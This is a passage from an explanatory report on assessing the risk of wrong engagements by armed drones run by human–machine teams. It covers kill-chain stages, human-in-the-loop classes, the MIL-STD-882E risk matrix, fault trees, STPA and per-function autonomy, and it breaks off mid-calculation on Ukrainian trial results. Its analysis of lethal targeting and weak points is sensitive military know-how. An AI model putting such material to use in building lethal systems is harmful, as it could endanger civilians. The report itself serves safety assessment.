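# Engineering risk assessment of human–machine teams in lethal drone operations

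## The questions an engineering risk assessment asks

An engineering risk assessment uses analysis and tests to estimate how likely each harmful outcome of a system is and how severe it would be. For armed drones, it has to cover the aircraft, the software that picks objects out of the video, the radio links that carry the video and commands, and the several people, often in different places, who fly the aircraft, watch the video and make decisions. The outcome of most concern is a wrong engagement, which is an attack on a person or object that was not the intended lawful target. The US Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) uses the somewhat wider term "unintended engagement", which also includes damage around a lawful target beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow.

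A human–machine team consists of the people, software, aircraft and links that together perform a military task. Not everyone uses the term so broadly. *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (Chen, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) requires only a partnership in which humans and machines pursue a shared objective through interaction and communication. *What, Why and When?* (Rickli, Mantellassi and Ladetto, 2024) also requires two-way communication, tasks that move fluidly between members and some real self-direction by the machine. If a drone operator finds a target with image-recognition software and then drops a payload on it, the paper treats the software as a tool. This narrower use of the term may well be right, but the dispute matters little to an engineer who counts failures, since misplaced trust in either a tool or a teammate can lead to an attack on the same wrong vehicle.

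In a hypothetical case, a drone searches a stretch of road for one type of military vehicle among civilian traffic. Software marks possible matches in the video, and a supervisor looks at them. The supervisor is the person who must approve, or can stop, the machine's proposals or actions.

### The stages of a strike

Military doctrine divides a strike on a target that turns up at short notice into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. In plainer words, these are find, identify, track, decide, attack and assess. Identification is part of "fix", at least on the reading that Italy recorded in a reservation to NATO's targeting doctrine, *AJP-3.9* (2016). The steps are colloquially called the kill chain, according to *C-UAS Kill Chain (F2T2EA)*, a page from The Lightning Press, which publishes military reference books. The list grew out of a 1996 speech by General Ronald Fogleman,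 then head of the US Air Force, who predicted that it would become possible to find, fix or track, and target anything that moves on the Earth's surface; "engage" and "assess" were added later, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Find, Fix, Track, Target, Engage, Assess* (2000).

Who performs each step? On the machine's side, the Department of Defense lists functions that a weapon may carry out while a person still selects the target: acquiring, tracking and identifying potential targets, cueing them to operators, ranking selected targets, timing the shot and guiding the weapon at the end of its flight. On the human side, CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, from a Washington research institute, describes a typical Ukrainian or Russian strike. Each drone has a pilot, an operator watches the sensor and electronic-warfare feeds, an engineer prepares the payload, and a commander makes the engagement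 call. That comes to three to six people for one small drone. Put together, the two lists suggest a division of labour like this:

| Stage | What happens | People | Machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find | An object of possible interest appears | Pilot flies, sensor operator watches | Detects objects and cues them to the operator |
| Identify | The team works out what the object is and where | Sensor operator checks the image | Proposes a label, such as a type of vehicle |
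| Track | The object stays in view | Pilot and sensor operator | Follows it from one image to the next |
| Decide | Someone judges whether to attack | Commander | May rank targets that a person has selected |
| Attack | The weapon goes to the target | Pilot, with a payload the engineer prepared | May time the shot and guide the weapon |
| Assess | The team establishes the effects | Sensor operator and commander | No function on the Department's list |

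This table sketches a small crew; a large aircraft flown from another continent involves more people at more stations. The commander's decision depends on information from the earlier rows, though public argument tends to focus on the row marked "decide". If the identification stage produces a wrong label, the commander may take it as fact.

### Who selects the target

People often describe the human as in, on or out of the loop, the cycle that runs from detection to attack. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) matches each phrase to a class of weapon in the Department's directive. With a human in the loop, a semi-autonomous weapon attacks only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. With a human on the loop, a supervised autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets by itself while an operator watches and can halt it. With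 the human out of the loop, nobody supervises the weapon in this way. The Department's general term, autonomous weapon system, covers any weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further action by a person, including supervised ones. These definitions are American, and the Congressional Research Service notes that international forums have not agreed on any.

The classes depend on the operator's role and very little on the machine's sophistication. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) gives remotely operated armed drones as an example of semi-autonomous weapons. A guided missile that homes in by itself on a target a person has chosen is in the same class. So a "semi-autonomous" weapon may detect, identify and track targets itself, and its operator may depend on it heavily.

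The invented drone could fall into any of the classes without a change to the aircraft. It is semi-autonomous if it proposes a vehicle and waits for the supervisor to select it. If it attacks unless the supervisor intervenes, it is a supervised autonomous weapon, and if no supervisor is watching, it is an unsupervised one. The Department of Defense does not count telling the drone to attack only this type of vehicle as a selection, because it treats a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not a particular model of tank, as a specific target group.

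For a risk estimate, the most important difference between the classes is what happens when the supervisor does nothing. If an attack needs approval, a distracted supervisor or a dead radio link leaves the vehicle unharmed, but if the supervisor has only a veto, the same distraction lets the attack go ahead.

Writers routinely confuse these classes, as Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* points out. CSIS, for example, states both that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy on the drone itself and that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine. CSIS also proposes widening the definition to cover higher-level software that assigns targets to drones. Whether or not the law adopts that change, it makes sense for an engineering assessment, because any software that selects targets is part of the system being assessed.

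The American definitions may soon change. A presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive, and in late July Just Security still described the update as pending. Practice may change too. Unpublished US targeting doctrine describes the present arrangement as human in the loop and describes future systems in which AI initiates actions while people monitor them, according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a June 2026 Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. If monitoring did replace approval, a system could act unless its supervisor intervened.

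### Probability and severity

Risk has two parts, the probability of an outcome and its severity. The Department of Defense distinguishes them when it asks designers to minimise "the probability and consequences of failures". It defines minimising as reducing unintended engagements to an acceptable level while still meeting the mission's objectives. A weapon that never attacked anything would carry no risk of a wrong engagement, but it could not carry out a strike.

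It is tempting to multiply probability by severity and report the product. Take two systems, with figures invented for the arithmetic and unconnected with the drone on the road:

- System A kills one bystander in 1 mission out of 100: 1/100 × 1 = 0.01 deaths per mission.
- System B kills forty bystanders in 1 mission out of 4,000: 1/4,000 × 40 = 0.01 deaths per mission.

The two systems differ even though multiplying probability by severity gives the same result for both. If engineers flew each system on 100 independent trial missions, with dummies in place of bystanders, the chance of seeing the fault at least once would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent, for system A and about 2.5 per cent for system B. A hundred missions without a fault would therefore be fair evidence that a system lacks A's fault, but almost no evidence that it lacks B's. Anyone who has to accept the risk needs to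 see each outcome separately, with its probability and severity.

### Engineering risk and perceived risk

*Risk Determination versus Risk Perception* (Lawless, 2022) divides risk assessment into an engineering part and a perceived part. The review was prompted in part by the US drone strike that killed ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021. Lawless describes the engineering part as cost–benefit analysis, which goes beyond estimating probability and severity because it also weighs what an attack would gain. Perceived risk is a person's or group's own judgement of a danger, whether or not analysis supports it. Lawless traces it to intuition, emotion and the media, and notes that in nuclear matters researchers have linked it strongly to trust.

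Crews and commanders can misperceive risk just as the public can. In Lawless's reading of his military case, the misperception lay inside the team, whose official determination of risk had itself become a one-sided perception. This differs from the usual picture, in which experts calculate the risk, the public worries, and the experts then explain. Perceived risk can also err in both directions. A crew may see a threat in a harmless car, and after a disaster people may come to fear a weapon so much that nobody uses it even where its use is warranted.

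Lawless proposes keeping the engineering question narrow and setting rival perceptions against each other, either in open debate or through a red team, an independent group assigned to argue against the prevailing view. His evidence comes from the clean-up of American nuclear weapons waste. The citizens' board at the Savannah River site decided by majority vote, the one at Hanford sought consensus, and the clean-up went faster at Savannah River. Lawless calls this a natural experiment, but two large sites differ in much besides their voting rules, and a drone crew may have only hours to decide, while a citizens' board has years. A more direct argument for a red team is that someone whose job is to argue that the vehicle is civilian will at least look for signs that it is.

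### The five questions

Lawless poses five engineering questions: whether anyone can assess the risk of operating the system as requested, whether the system could come to act autonomously, whether the machine can solve its problem, how uncertain that problem is, and whether handoffs between teams of humans and machines add to the difficulty. He lists them in one short paragraph and does not answer them one by one. He then presents a mathematical model of teams, in which uncertainty about a team's structure multiplied by uncertainty about its performance equals a constant. He says the constant is currently unknown, so the model cannot be used to calculate the probability of a wrong engagement. The questions are still useful as a list of problems for others to work on.

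The words "as requested" matter because engineers can estimate the invented drone's risk only for a particular road, weather and mix of traffic. A system's operating conditions are the terrain, weather, targets, traffic and interference for which engineers designed and tested it. If a commander's request falls outside those conditions, the correct finding may be that no estimate is possible.

Assessors have to decide whether to allow autonomy for each function rather than for the whole aircraft, because a drone might follow a vehicle well without human help and still be unfit to choose which vehicle to attack.

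To judge from a test score whether the machine can solve its problem, the engineer needs to know which cases the score covers. Lawless's review gives a commercial example. Facebook's chief operating officer stated that the company's algorithms had detected 91 per cent of the 1.5 million posts it had detained under its hate-speech policies. A data scientist at the company estimated that it was deleting less than 5 per cent of all the hate speech on the site. Both figures can be true, because the first is a share of the posts already caught and the second is a share of all the hate speech on the site. If a supplier reports that the drone's software is right 95 times in 100 (another invented figure), the engineer has to ask which 100 cases were counted.

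The system can also score well over thousands of vehicles and still misidentify the one now on the screen, which may be half hidden by trees. Lawless goes further and doubts that machine learning can help a team facing uncertainty or conflict at all, because its methods assume that new cases resemble the training data. One company's content filter in 2021 is weak evidence for such a broad claim. The narrower concern about training data does apply to the drone, because an adversary has good reason to make military vehicles look different from the training images.

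A handoff is a transfer of control or target information from one person, team, station or machine to another. Handoffs can cause a team to fail even when each member performs acceptably. For example, a sensor operator reports a vehicle as a possible match, the message passes through two more people, and the commander hears that the vehicle has been confirmed.

### The order of the work

An assessment starts with a description of the strike process and a list of what can go wrong in it. The next step is to decide which functions the machine may perform alone. Tests then measure how well the machine recognises its target, and further measurements show how far to trust its identification of a single vehicle. The engineer next estimates how often a supervisor catches an error and what goes wrong when control or target information is handed over. The engineer combines these estimates into a figure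 for the whole system, and someone with the authority to do so accepts the risk, limits it or refuses it.

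## Describing the strike process and listing what can go wrong

An analyst must decide what belongs to a system before listing how it can fail. American military programmes do this work under the standard MIL-STD-882. The main text of its current edition, the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), includes personnel in its definition of a system, along with the hardware, software, material, facilities, data and services needed to perform a function in a stated environment.

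### The invented example and its boundary

On one search, the invented drone examines 1,000 vehicles, of which 20 are the military type it is looking for and 980 are civilian. These figures are also invented and stay the same in every later calculation. Whenever the software classifies a vehicle as a match, it sends an alert with an image to one supervisor, who approves or rejects it. No weapon is supposed to be used against a vehicle without that approval. The base rate, which is the share of examined vehicles that really are targets, is 20/1,000, or 2 per cent. The software therefore has 980 opportunities to raise a wrong alert and 20 to raise a right one.

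The system boundary must include the aircraft, camera, weapon, recognition software, radio link, screen and supervisor. It should also include the description of the target type loaded before the flight, since an outdated description would cause errors in every later step. The road, weather and traffic are operating conditions outside the boundary.

The worst event an analysis can identify depends on where the analyst draws the system boundary. If the boundary stops at the software's output, the worst event is a false alert, which a supplier can fairly call harmless because a person will check it. If the boundary also includes the human supervisor, the worst event is a wrong engagement, and the analyst has to find out whether the supervisor actually checks the alerts.

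An adversary is also outside the boundary but can interfere with what is inside it. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems Safety*, Hall (2017), an analyst for the US Joint Staff, warned that opponents can deceive or hack such systems in ways that would not work on people, because a machine lacks the common sense to notice faulty data. Hall also listed jamming of sensors and links among the dangers.

### From causes to hazards

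A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm. The Department of Defense distinguishes it from its causes and from the mishap, the harmful event that may follow. In a drone strike, sun glare and a tired supervisor are causes, a weapon committed to a civilian vehicle is the hazard, and the deaths of the people inside are the mishap. A sunshade on the camera removes one cause, but the hazard remains as long as another cause can produce it.

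To find hazards, the analyst goes through each stage of the strike and each connection between people and machines, and looks for states that could lead to harm. The standard directs programmes to accident records, experience with similar systems and the knowledge and abilities of the users, and it covers the whole life of the equipment, including storage and disposal. A short list for the invented drone might read:

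- a weapon committed to a civilian vehicle
- a weapon committed to the right vehicle while civilians stand beside it
- a weapon in flight that nobody can call off
- an armed aircraft that has lost its link
- a live weapon near the ground crew

Local knowledge can add to the list of what can go wrong. *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response (CHMR)* (DeLuca and Vega, 2024) describes civilian environment teams, which inform red teams about the people and services in an area and help to reduce bias in identifying targets. Such a team might know that traders on the road the drone is watching drive old army lorries and could be mistaken for soldiers, a risk that studying the aircraft would not reveal.

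### Severity, probability and the risk matrix

Once a hazard is listed, the Department of Defense requires programmes to assign the mishap it could cause to one of four severity categories. A mishap is Catastrophic if it could cause a death, permanent total disability, irreversible significant environmental damage or a loss of at least $10 million. Critical covers permanent partial disability, injuries that may put three or more people in hospital, serious but reversible environmental damage, or a loss of $1 million to $10 million. Marginal covers lesser injuries and losses that involve at least one lost working day or $100,000, and Negligible covers anything below that.

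Probability has six levels. The last, Eliminated, applies only when the hazard can no longer occur, and training or warnings cannot reduce a hazard to that level. The other five combine with severity to give a risk level. The ranges in this table come from an optional appendix, though the main text also defines Improbable as less than one in a million.

| Probability level | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
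|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent (1 in 10 or more) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable (from 1 in 100 to below 1 in 10) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional (from 1 in 1,000 to below 1 in 100) | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote (from 1 in a million to below 1 in 1,000) | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable (below 1 in a million) | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

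A weapon committed to a civilian vehicle could kill someone, so the severity is Catastrophic, and the risk is at least Medium unless the hazard is Eliminated. Catastrophic has no upper limit, so one death and forty deaths receive the same severity. In the earlier arithmetic, system A causes one death in 1 mission out of 100, and system B causes forty in 1 out of 4,000. The matrix rates A as Probable and High and B as Remote and Serious, which ranks B below A even though both average the same number of deaths per mission. An assessor who reports only the matrix cell therefore omits the number of deaths.

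The result also depends on what the analyst divides by. The standard permits many denominators, among them flight hours, missile firings and years of service. Suppose that some weapon causes one wrong engagement in 500 searches, each covering 1,000 vehicles. (This illustrates the division and is not an estimate for the invented drone.)

- Per search: 1/500 = 0.002, which is Occasional, so the risk is High.
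- Per vehicle examined: 1/500,000 = 0.000002, which is Remote, so the risk is Serious.

The same weapon on the same road is now rated one risk level lower. Programmes must record the numerical definitions they use, and anyone reading a risk level should ask for them. The names of the levels can also differ. An Air Force supplement for one test centre, AEDC, uses "Medium" for what the standard's matrix calls "Serious".

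The Department of Defense ranks the ways to reduce a risk. Designers should first try to remove the hazard, then change the design to lower its probability or severity, then add engineered safety features, then warnings, and only after that rely on procedures and training. Where a mishap could be Catastrophic or Critical, programmes should avoid relying on procedures and training alone. An instruction that tells the drone's supervisor to look carefully is therefore among the weakest protections available. *Leveraging ISO 26262-2018 to Support MIL-STD-882E Compliance* (2025) notes that MIL-STD-882E gives little definition of which protections suit which level of risk, and draws on a civilian safety standard to help address this.

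### How much the software does without a person

The Department of Defense assesses software separately because it considers the probability of failure of a single software function "difficult at best" to determine, and rules out basing it on historical data. A piece of software usually serves one application and does not wear out, unlike a brake part, whose wear rate engineers can measure over thousands of copies. The department's standard therefore ranks software by how much control it has and how much chance people or other systems have to intervene.

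| Category | Name | What the software does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Autonomous | Controls hazardous hardware with no assured chance for anyone to detect trouble and intervene |
| 2 | Semi-autonomous | Controls such hardware but leaves time for independent safeguards, or displays information on which an operator must act at once to prevent harm |
| 3 | Redundant fault tolerant | Issues commands that a person or another system must complete, or supplies critical information for decisions, with independent safeguards against each hazardous condition |
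| 4 | Influential | Supplies less critical information for decisions, where avoiding harm does not depend on operator action |
| 5 | No safety impact | Has no control over anything that affects safety and supplies no information about it |

These category names conflict with the terms in the Department's directive on autonomous weapons. The software of what the directive calls a supervised autonomous weapon could fall into category 2, "semi-autonomous", if the supervisor has time to stop it. It is therefore safer to refer to the categories by number.

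The invented drone's software only sends alerts, and the supervisor has to complete the action. This fits category 3 better than category 4, which the standard reserves for information with minor consequences. But category 3 also assumes independent safeguards, and the drone has only one supervisor, who looks at a picture from the same camera that the software used. A cautious analyst would therefore put the software in category 2 until someone shows that the safeguards exist. If the supervisor had only a veto, the software would be in category 2 when there was time to use the veto and in category 1 when there was not.

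The category and the severity together determine how much checking the software needs. For a Catastrophic mishap, categories 1 and 2 require analysis of the software's requirements, architecture, design and code, as well as in-depth safety testing. Category 3 requires the same work except for the code analysis. A programme must either do the work required at the top level or document the software's contribution to the risk as High. It seems right that missing evidence counts against the system. Code analysis may add less than expected for image-recognition software, though, because its behaviour depends mostly on numbers learned from example pictures, and a reviewer can read every line of code without finding out which lorries it will mistake for a target.

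### Which edition is in force

The first edition of the standard dates from 1969. In June 2026, a commercial catalogue entry, GlobalSpec's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), still listed edition E with Change 1, dated 27 September 2023, as active and most current. A successor has been in preparation for years. *MIL-STD-882E* (DeLuca and Vega, 2024) reports that a technical group had found 62 gaps in edition E by October 2024, and that edition F would follow only if a joint working group recommended it and the Pentagon's standards council approved. The working group had earlier identified 31 non-government standards as possible replacements, but it found only one worth a full evaluation and rejected that one partly because it had no mandatory risk matrix (Hales, 2023, *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status*).

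Change 1 brought civilian harm into a standard written largely around accidents to equipment and personnel. Hales explains that an action plan on civilian harm had called for safety reviews to consider features such as a planned way to abort a weapon after launch and an adjustable explosive yield. The new text defines civilian harm and lists it among the subjects on which programmes should identify requirements. The definition covers more than wrong engagements, since it includes civilians killed in an attack on the intended vehicle. Hales's list of changes does not include the severity categories or the matrix, so the standard still appears to put one death and forty deaths in the same category.

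The mandatory part of the 2012 text requires a "systematic analysis process" to find hazards but does not prescribe a method. Fault trees, STPA and paired decision loops are three candidates, and each can be tested on the hazard of a weapon committed to a civilian vehicle.

### Fault trees

In a fault tree, the analyst puts the unwanted event at the top and works back to the combinations of events that could produce it. An "or" gate means that any one of the events below it is enough. An "and" gate means that all of them must happen. For the invented drone, the top event has an "or" gate with three branches:

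- **Mistaken approval:** the software raises an alert on a civilian vehicle *and* the supervisor approves it.
- **Switched vehicle:** the supervisor approves a genuine target *and* the weapon goes to another vehicle.
- **Release without approval:** a fault or a hostile command sends the weapon off by itself.

The analyst then breaks each event down into its possible causes. A false alert might come from glare, an outdated target description or vehicles that look alike. The supervisor might approve it because the picture is poor, time is short or earlier alerts were right.

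The tree makes weak points easy to see. Release without approval can need only one fault, unless designers add an independent lock, whereas a mistaken approval takes errors by both the software and the supervisor. That second protection may be worth less than it looks. A blurred picture can mislead both, and an analyst who draws the two errors as separate events will miss the connection. This is dependence, the tendency of two checks to fail on the same cases. A careful analyst enters the blurred picture under both events, so that anyone who later puts numbers on the tree knows that they cannot simply multiply. (An event tree runs the other way, forward from a starting event to its possible outcomes.)

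Fault trees can include human errors such as "the supervisor approves a false alert", so the common objection that they deal only with broken components is a little unfair. But they offer little help in explaining why a trained supervisor with working equipment would make that error. A tree also contains only what its author thought of, and it handles timing poorly. For example, a single box marked "supervisor approves" doesn't show that approval may be safe at one moment and dangerous ten seconds later.

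### STPA

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) starts with how a system is controlled instead of how its parts fail. *A System-Theoretic Approach to Risk Analysis* (Gregorian and Yoo, 2021), a thesis by two serving American officers, applies it in four steps to a future helicopter-type aircraft. The analyst states the losses and hazards to prevent, diagrams who or what controls each part of the system, identifies unsafe control actions, and works out scenarios that could lead to them even if no component breaks.

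In the drone's control diagram, the supervisor sends approvals and rejections down to the machine, and the machine sends alerts and pictures back up. The analyst takes one action, such as approval, and considers when it would be unsafe to give it, withhold it, give it at the wrong time or keep it in force too long. Approving a strike on a civilian vehicle is unsafe, but late approval can be too. While the supervisor studies the picture, two similar vehicles may pass behind a building, and the drone may follow the wrong one when they emerge. An approval that stays valid for several minutes creates the same danger, even if the supervisor gave it promptly. Withholding approval cannot cause a strike on the wrong vehicle if the system waits for approval before firing.

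The analyst then looks for reasons. Perhaps the screen shows a close-up of the vehicle and leaves out the queue of similar civilian lorries around it. The weapon then hits a trader's lorry even though the camera works, the software reports the best match it has found, and the supervisor follows the procedure. The diagram can also show that the designers left out a control, such as a command to stop the weapon if the supervisor notices the mistake after launch. A list of broken parts would not reveal that omission.

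STPA does not produce probabilities, so its users can end up with dozens of scenarios and no sense of which are common. An analyst who draws the control diagram wrongly will also search in the wrong places. To rank the results, Gregorian and Yoo replace probability with a measure of how effective the safeguards are. Their levels run from reduction by system design, to detection with a response, to training and procedures. This is a sensible way to decide what to fix, but a commander cannot learn from it how often the weapon will hit a civilian vehicle, because a strong safeguard against a constant threat may fail more often than a weak safeguard against a rare one.

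In their thesis, Gregorian and Yoo also criticize the standard's risk matrix, arguing that hazards nobody can quantify get overlooked until an accident occurs. The standard allows verbal descriptions of probability where no data exist, so the matrix does not strictly exclude such hazards. But an analyst has to know about a hazard before grading it, and STPA helps analysts identify hazards.

### Paired decision loops

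Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, offer a checklist for software that learns from examples, which fault trees and control diagrams lack. Their method, which builds on earlier work by LaMonica and colleagues, gives the human and the machine each a decision loop (observe, orient, decide, act), and the two loops may run at very different speeds. The analyst marks every point where one side passes something to the other, applies general types of failure to that exchange, makes them specific to the system, and traces their causes and effects through the diagram.

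For information passing from machine to human, Larwood and colleagues pose six questions about the machine's behaviour. Applied to an alert from the invented drone, they look like this:

| Question | General meaning | For the drone's alert |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | How probable is an acceptable output? | How often is the label right for lorries, buses and farm vehicles separately? |
| Bias | Do the errors have a persistent pattern? | Do most false alerts concern one make of civilian lorry? |
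| Variability | Does the same input always give the same output? | Does the same picture produce an alert once and none the next time? |
| Stability | Does a small change in input change the output greatly? | Can a shadow turn a civilian vehicle into a match? |
| Uncertainty | How does the machine handle and report confidence? | Does a blurred picture lower the confidence that the supervisor sees? |
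| Robustness | Does performance decline gradually near the edge of the design conditions? | Does light haze cause a few more errors or a great many? |

The distinctions are useful because the remedies differ. More training images might correct a bias against one make of lorry but do little for an alert that flickers on and off as the light changes. Larwood and colleagues suggest that a later stage could reduce this flickering by ignoring small fluctuations.

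They also compare how the designer meant people to use the output with how people actually use it, under the headings of use, misuse, abuse and disuse. The same software fault, such as flickering alerts, can lead to disuse or misuse. A supervisor who has seen too many of these alerts may start to dismiss all of them, including the correct ones, which is disuse. Another may approve them without understanding them, which is misuse and far more dangerous to civilians.

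The worked case in Larwood and colleagues concerns air traffic control, not a strike. An invented system recommends where to fit an unplanned landing into the queue, and the controller may accept the recommendation or follow another plan. A real incident in December 2023 inspired the case. A controller with a heavy workload missed an opportunity to give an earlier landing to an aircraft that had declared a fuel emergency. The invented system's recommended sequence may change too often, make no sense to the controller or take too long to understand. Larwood and colleagues give two possible causes for a recommendation that the controller cannot understand: data at the edge of the design conditions and large reactions to small changes in input.

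The case resembles the drone in that one person under time pressure receives a machine's proposal. But the paper does not test its method on a working system or compare it with other methods, so it is unknown whether analysts who use it find more hazards. Larwood and colleagues do not claim that their questions are exhaustive, and they offer no fixed procedure for tracing failures. They intend the method to supplement conventional safety engineering, which is still necessary for the drone because an analyst who studies only exchanges between human and machine could easily overlook a wiring fault that releases the weapon without any exchange.

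### From safety requirements to software requirements

Once engineers identify a hazard, they can write a requirement to prevent it, such as "no weapon may go to a vehicle that is not of the target type". They then need to turn this into software requirements and verify that the software meets them. *Beyond Human Error*, a short project description from CRUSER, a robotics consortium at the US Naval Postgraduate School, argues that no current method links "desired system-level invariants" (conditions that must always hold) to software or control requirements that engineers can state formally and verify. It describes human–machine teams as a particular difficulty and considers current assurance methods, including MIL-STD-882E, inadequate for the task.

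A project summary is weaker evidence than a survey of the field, because people proposing research have reason to stress what is missing. The view also seems too broad for some parts of the drone. To prevent release without approval, engineers can require the weapon to stay locked unless it receives a valid approval for that particular vehicle, and they can check the lock's logic in every state. They cannot prove that the recognition software will "label only vehicles of the target type", because nobody can define that type exactly in terms of the brightness of points in a picture, under every light and angle. They have to test it on samples instead. A specification also cannot guarantee how the supervisor will respond to the fortieth alert of the day.

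In its description of system safety, the Department of Defense calls it imperative to develop the discipline further for autonomous systems and artificial intelligence. For now, an analyst can give the designers of the invented drone a firm requirement for the lock, but only a target error rate for the software that recognises vehicles.

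## Deciding which functions the machine can perform alone

Engineers have to judge autonomy one function at a time because they can test some parts of a drone more completely than others. They can check the logic of a weapon lock in every state, but they can only sample the performance of recognition software. The main functions in a drone strike are navigation, search, identification, tracking, attack and abort (calling off an attack that has already begun).

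Assigning a single level of autonomy to the whole aircraft hides these differences. In June 2026, Ukraine's defence ministry announced an interceptor system that automates 95 per cent of the work of shooting down an attack drone, from launch to impact. The operator still selects the target, according to *Next-generation interceptors*, a report by the Ukrainian news agency UNN. The remaining 5 per cent therefore includes the choice of what to destroy, which matters far more than other steps.

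The Pentagon's directive requires "appropriate" human judgment over the use of force. According to a 2018 government paper quoted by the Congressional Research Service, the appropriate level can differ "even across different functions in a weapon system", so American policy leaves room to judge each function separately.

### Four functions, each with its own level

A widely used scheme for describing such mixtures comes from human factors, the study of how people work with equipment. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation*, divided the work that a machine can take over into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each function can be anything from fully manual to fully automatic, and one system can have four different levels. For the invented drone, they might look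 like this:

| Function | On the invented drone | Level of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Scanning the road and following vehicles | High: the software does this alone |
| Analysing information | Comparing vehicles with the target type | High: the software sorts all 1,000, and the supervisor sees only its alerts |
| Choosing an action | Deciding whether to attack | Middle: the software proposes, and nothing happens until the supervisor approves |
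| Carrying out the action | Following the approved vehicle and steering the weapon | High: the machine does this alone after approval |

A human approves every strike by this drone, but this approval covers only the third row. In the second row, the software dismisses vehicles without review, so the supervisor cannot catch a target that the software missed. Tracking belongs to two rows, and its errors have different consequences in each. The supervisor loses a picture if the drone loses a vehicle before approval, but the weapon may go somewhere else if this happens after approval.

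The scheme rates automation in choosing an action on a ten-point scale, from 1 (the computer gives no help) to 10 (the computer acts and ignores the person). At level 5, the computer carries out its proposal if the person approves. At level 6, it goes ahead unless the person vetoes the proposal within a limited time. The hypothetical drone is at level 5. Moving to level 6 looks like any other step on the scale, but it replaces the person's approval with a veto.

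Real weapons also have different levels of automation for different functions. Anduril, an American arms company, built its Altius drones to recognise and track targets by themselves, but its chief executive said in 2023 that an operator must still make the final decision on an attack, as Just Security reports. A policy change could raise the level of automation for that decision alone.

Parasuraman and colleagues wanted designers to consider first how automation affects human performance, and then how reliable it is and what consequences its errors have. They did not set a threshold for these criteria, so an engineer still needs a way to decide whether a particular function is fit to run alone.

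### Five questions for each function

Can anyone write down exactly what the function must do? Can a test measure whether it did so? Do the operating conditions have limits that someone can state and check? Would a person have time to intervene? And if the function fails, does the system end up in a state that harms nobody? These are one engineer's answers for the invented drone, where "attack" means only steering the weapon to a vehicle that the supervisor has approved:

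| Function | Specify? | Measure? | Known limits? | Time to intervene? | Safe if it fails? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | Yes: stay in a corridor | Yes | Yes, if tests included jamming | Usually minutes | Mostly: turn back or land |
| Search | Yes: look at every vehicle | Yes, with staged traffic | Partly: dust and trees vary | Yes | Yes for civilians: no alert, no attack |
| Identification | Only by example | Only on samples | No: an adversary can alter vehicles | Yes, if the attack waits | Only if someone catches the wrong label |
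| Tracking | Yes: stay on one vehicle | Yes | Partly: similar vehicles may cross | Perhaps seconds | Yes, if a lost track cancels approval |
| Attack | Yes: hit the approved vehicle | Yes | Partly: smoke, speed, bystanders | Very little | No: a miss can kill |
| Abort | Yes: stop on stated conditions | Yes | Yes, if safe ground is in reach | Often none | No: the attack continues |

Identification has the weakest row. The software can still be used, but its output should remain a proposal until tests show how often it is wrong. Navigation does much better, though it can become less reliable over long distances. UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* quotes an expert who warns that on a 200-kilometre flight without contact, a system error could make the drone a threat to friendly forces or civilians.

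It is easy to overestimate how much time a supervisor will have to decide. In *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams*, van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues (2023) point out that a person with too little time or information was never in control, and may take the blame for a bad design. They compare this with a car that suddenly returns control to its driver in difficult traffic. One remedy is to move the human decision earlier, which they call prior control. The supervisor then has longer to think but knows less about the situation at the moment of impact, because a bus, for example, may have pulled up beside the target since the approval. They conclude that a good design will usually settle as much as possible in advance and still allow late corrections.

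A failed abort leaves the original danger in place, but abort is still the function an engineer should be most willing to automate. A needless abort wastes a weapon and may let a target escape, which can lead to deaths if that target is firing on someone, but a needless attack kills whoever is in the targeted vehicle. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires them to complete an attack within limits of time and area that match the commander's intentions, and otherwise to end it or get further input from the operator. A drone that has lost its radio link cannot get that input, so its abort function has to work without a link.

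### Onboard guidance in Ukraine

Jamming has made it common in Ukraine for a pilot to fly a drone towards the target and for onboard software to steer the last stretch, even if the radio link fails. Oleksii Hetman, a military analyst, told UNN that the software compares camera images with stored examples and adjusts the engines or control surfaces to keep the drone heading for the match. He added that it does not understand the situation as an operator does. Valle (2026), in *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina*, a report in the Norwegian technical press, also found that people still flew the drones manually to the target area.

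The operator therefore still chooses the area and, in most of these systems, the target. Soldiers also decide on each mission whether to use the guidance, according to РБК-Украина's *Дрон сам находит и уничтожает цель*, a Ukrainian news report, although its headline translates as "The drone finds and destroys the target by itself". According to defence ministry figures in LB.ua's *У Brave1 розповіли як тестують донаведення дронів на рухомі наземні цілі* (2026), Ukrainian forces use more than 70 types of system with AI and computer vision to hit targets, and more than 200 companies make AI drones.

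Good figures on accuracy are harder to find. In September 2026, Ukraine's Ministry of Defence and Brave1, a state-backed defence technology cluster, announced the results of what they called the first large trial under a single scenario. According to the ministry's *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones*, each drone had to fly 2 kilometres, lock on to a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away, and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls. Seven companies had up to three attempts each and needed two hits to pass. Six passed, and the ministry recommended their products for purchase.

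This is a pass mark and not a hit rate. If a drone hits with probability p on each independent attempt, its chance of at least two hits in three is 3p² − 2p³:

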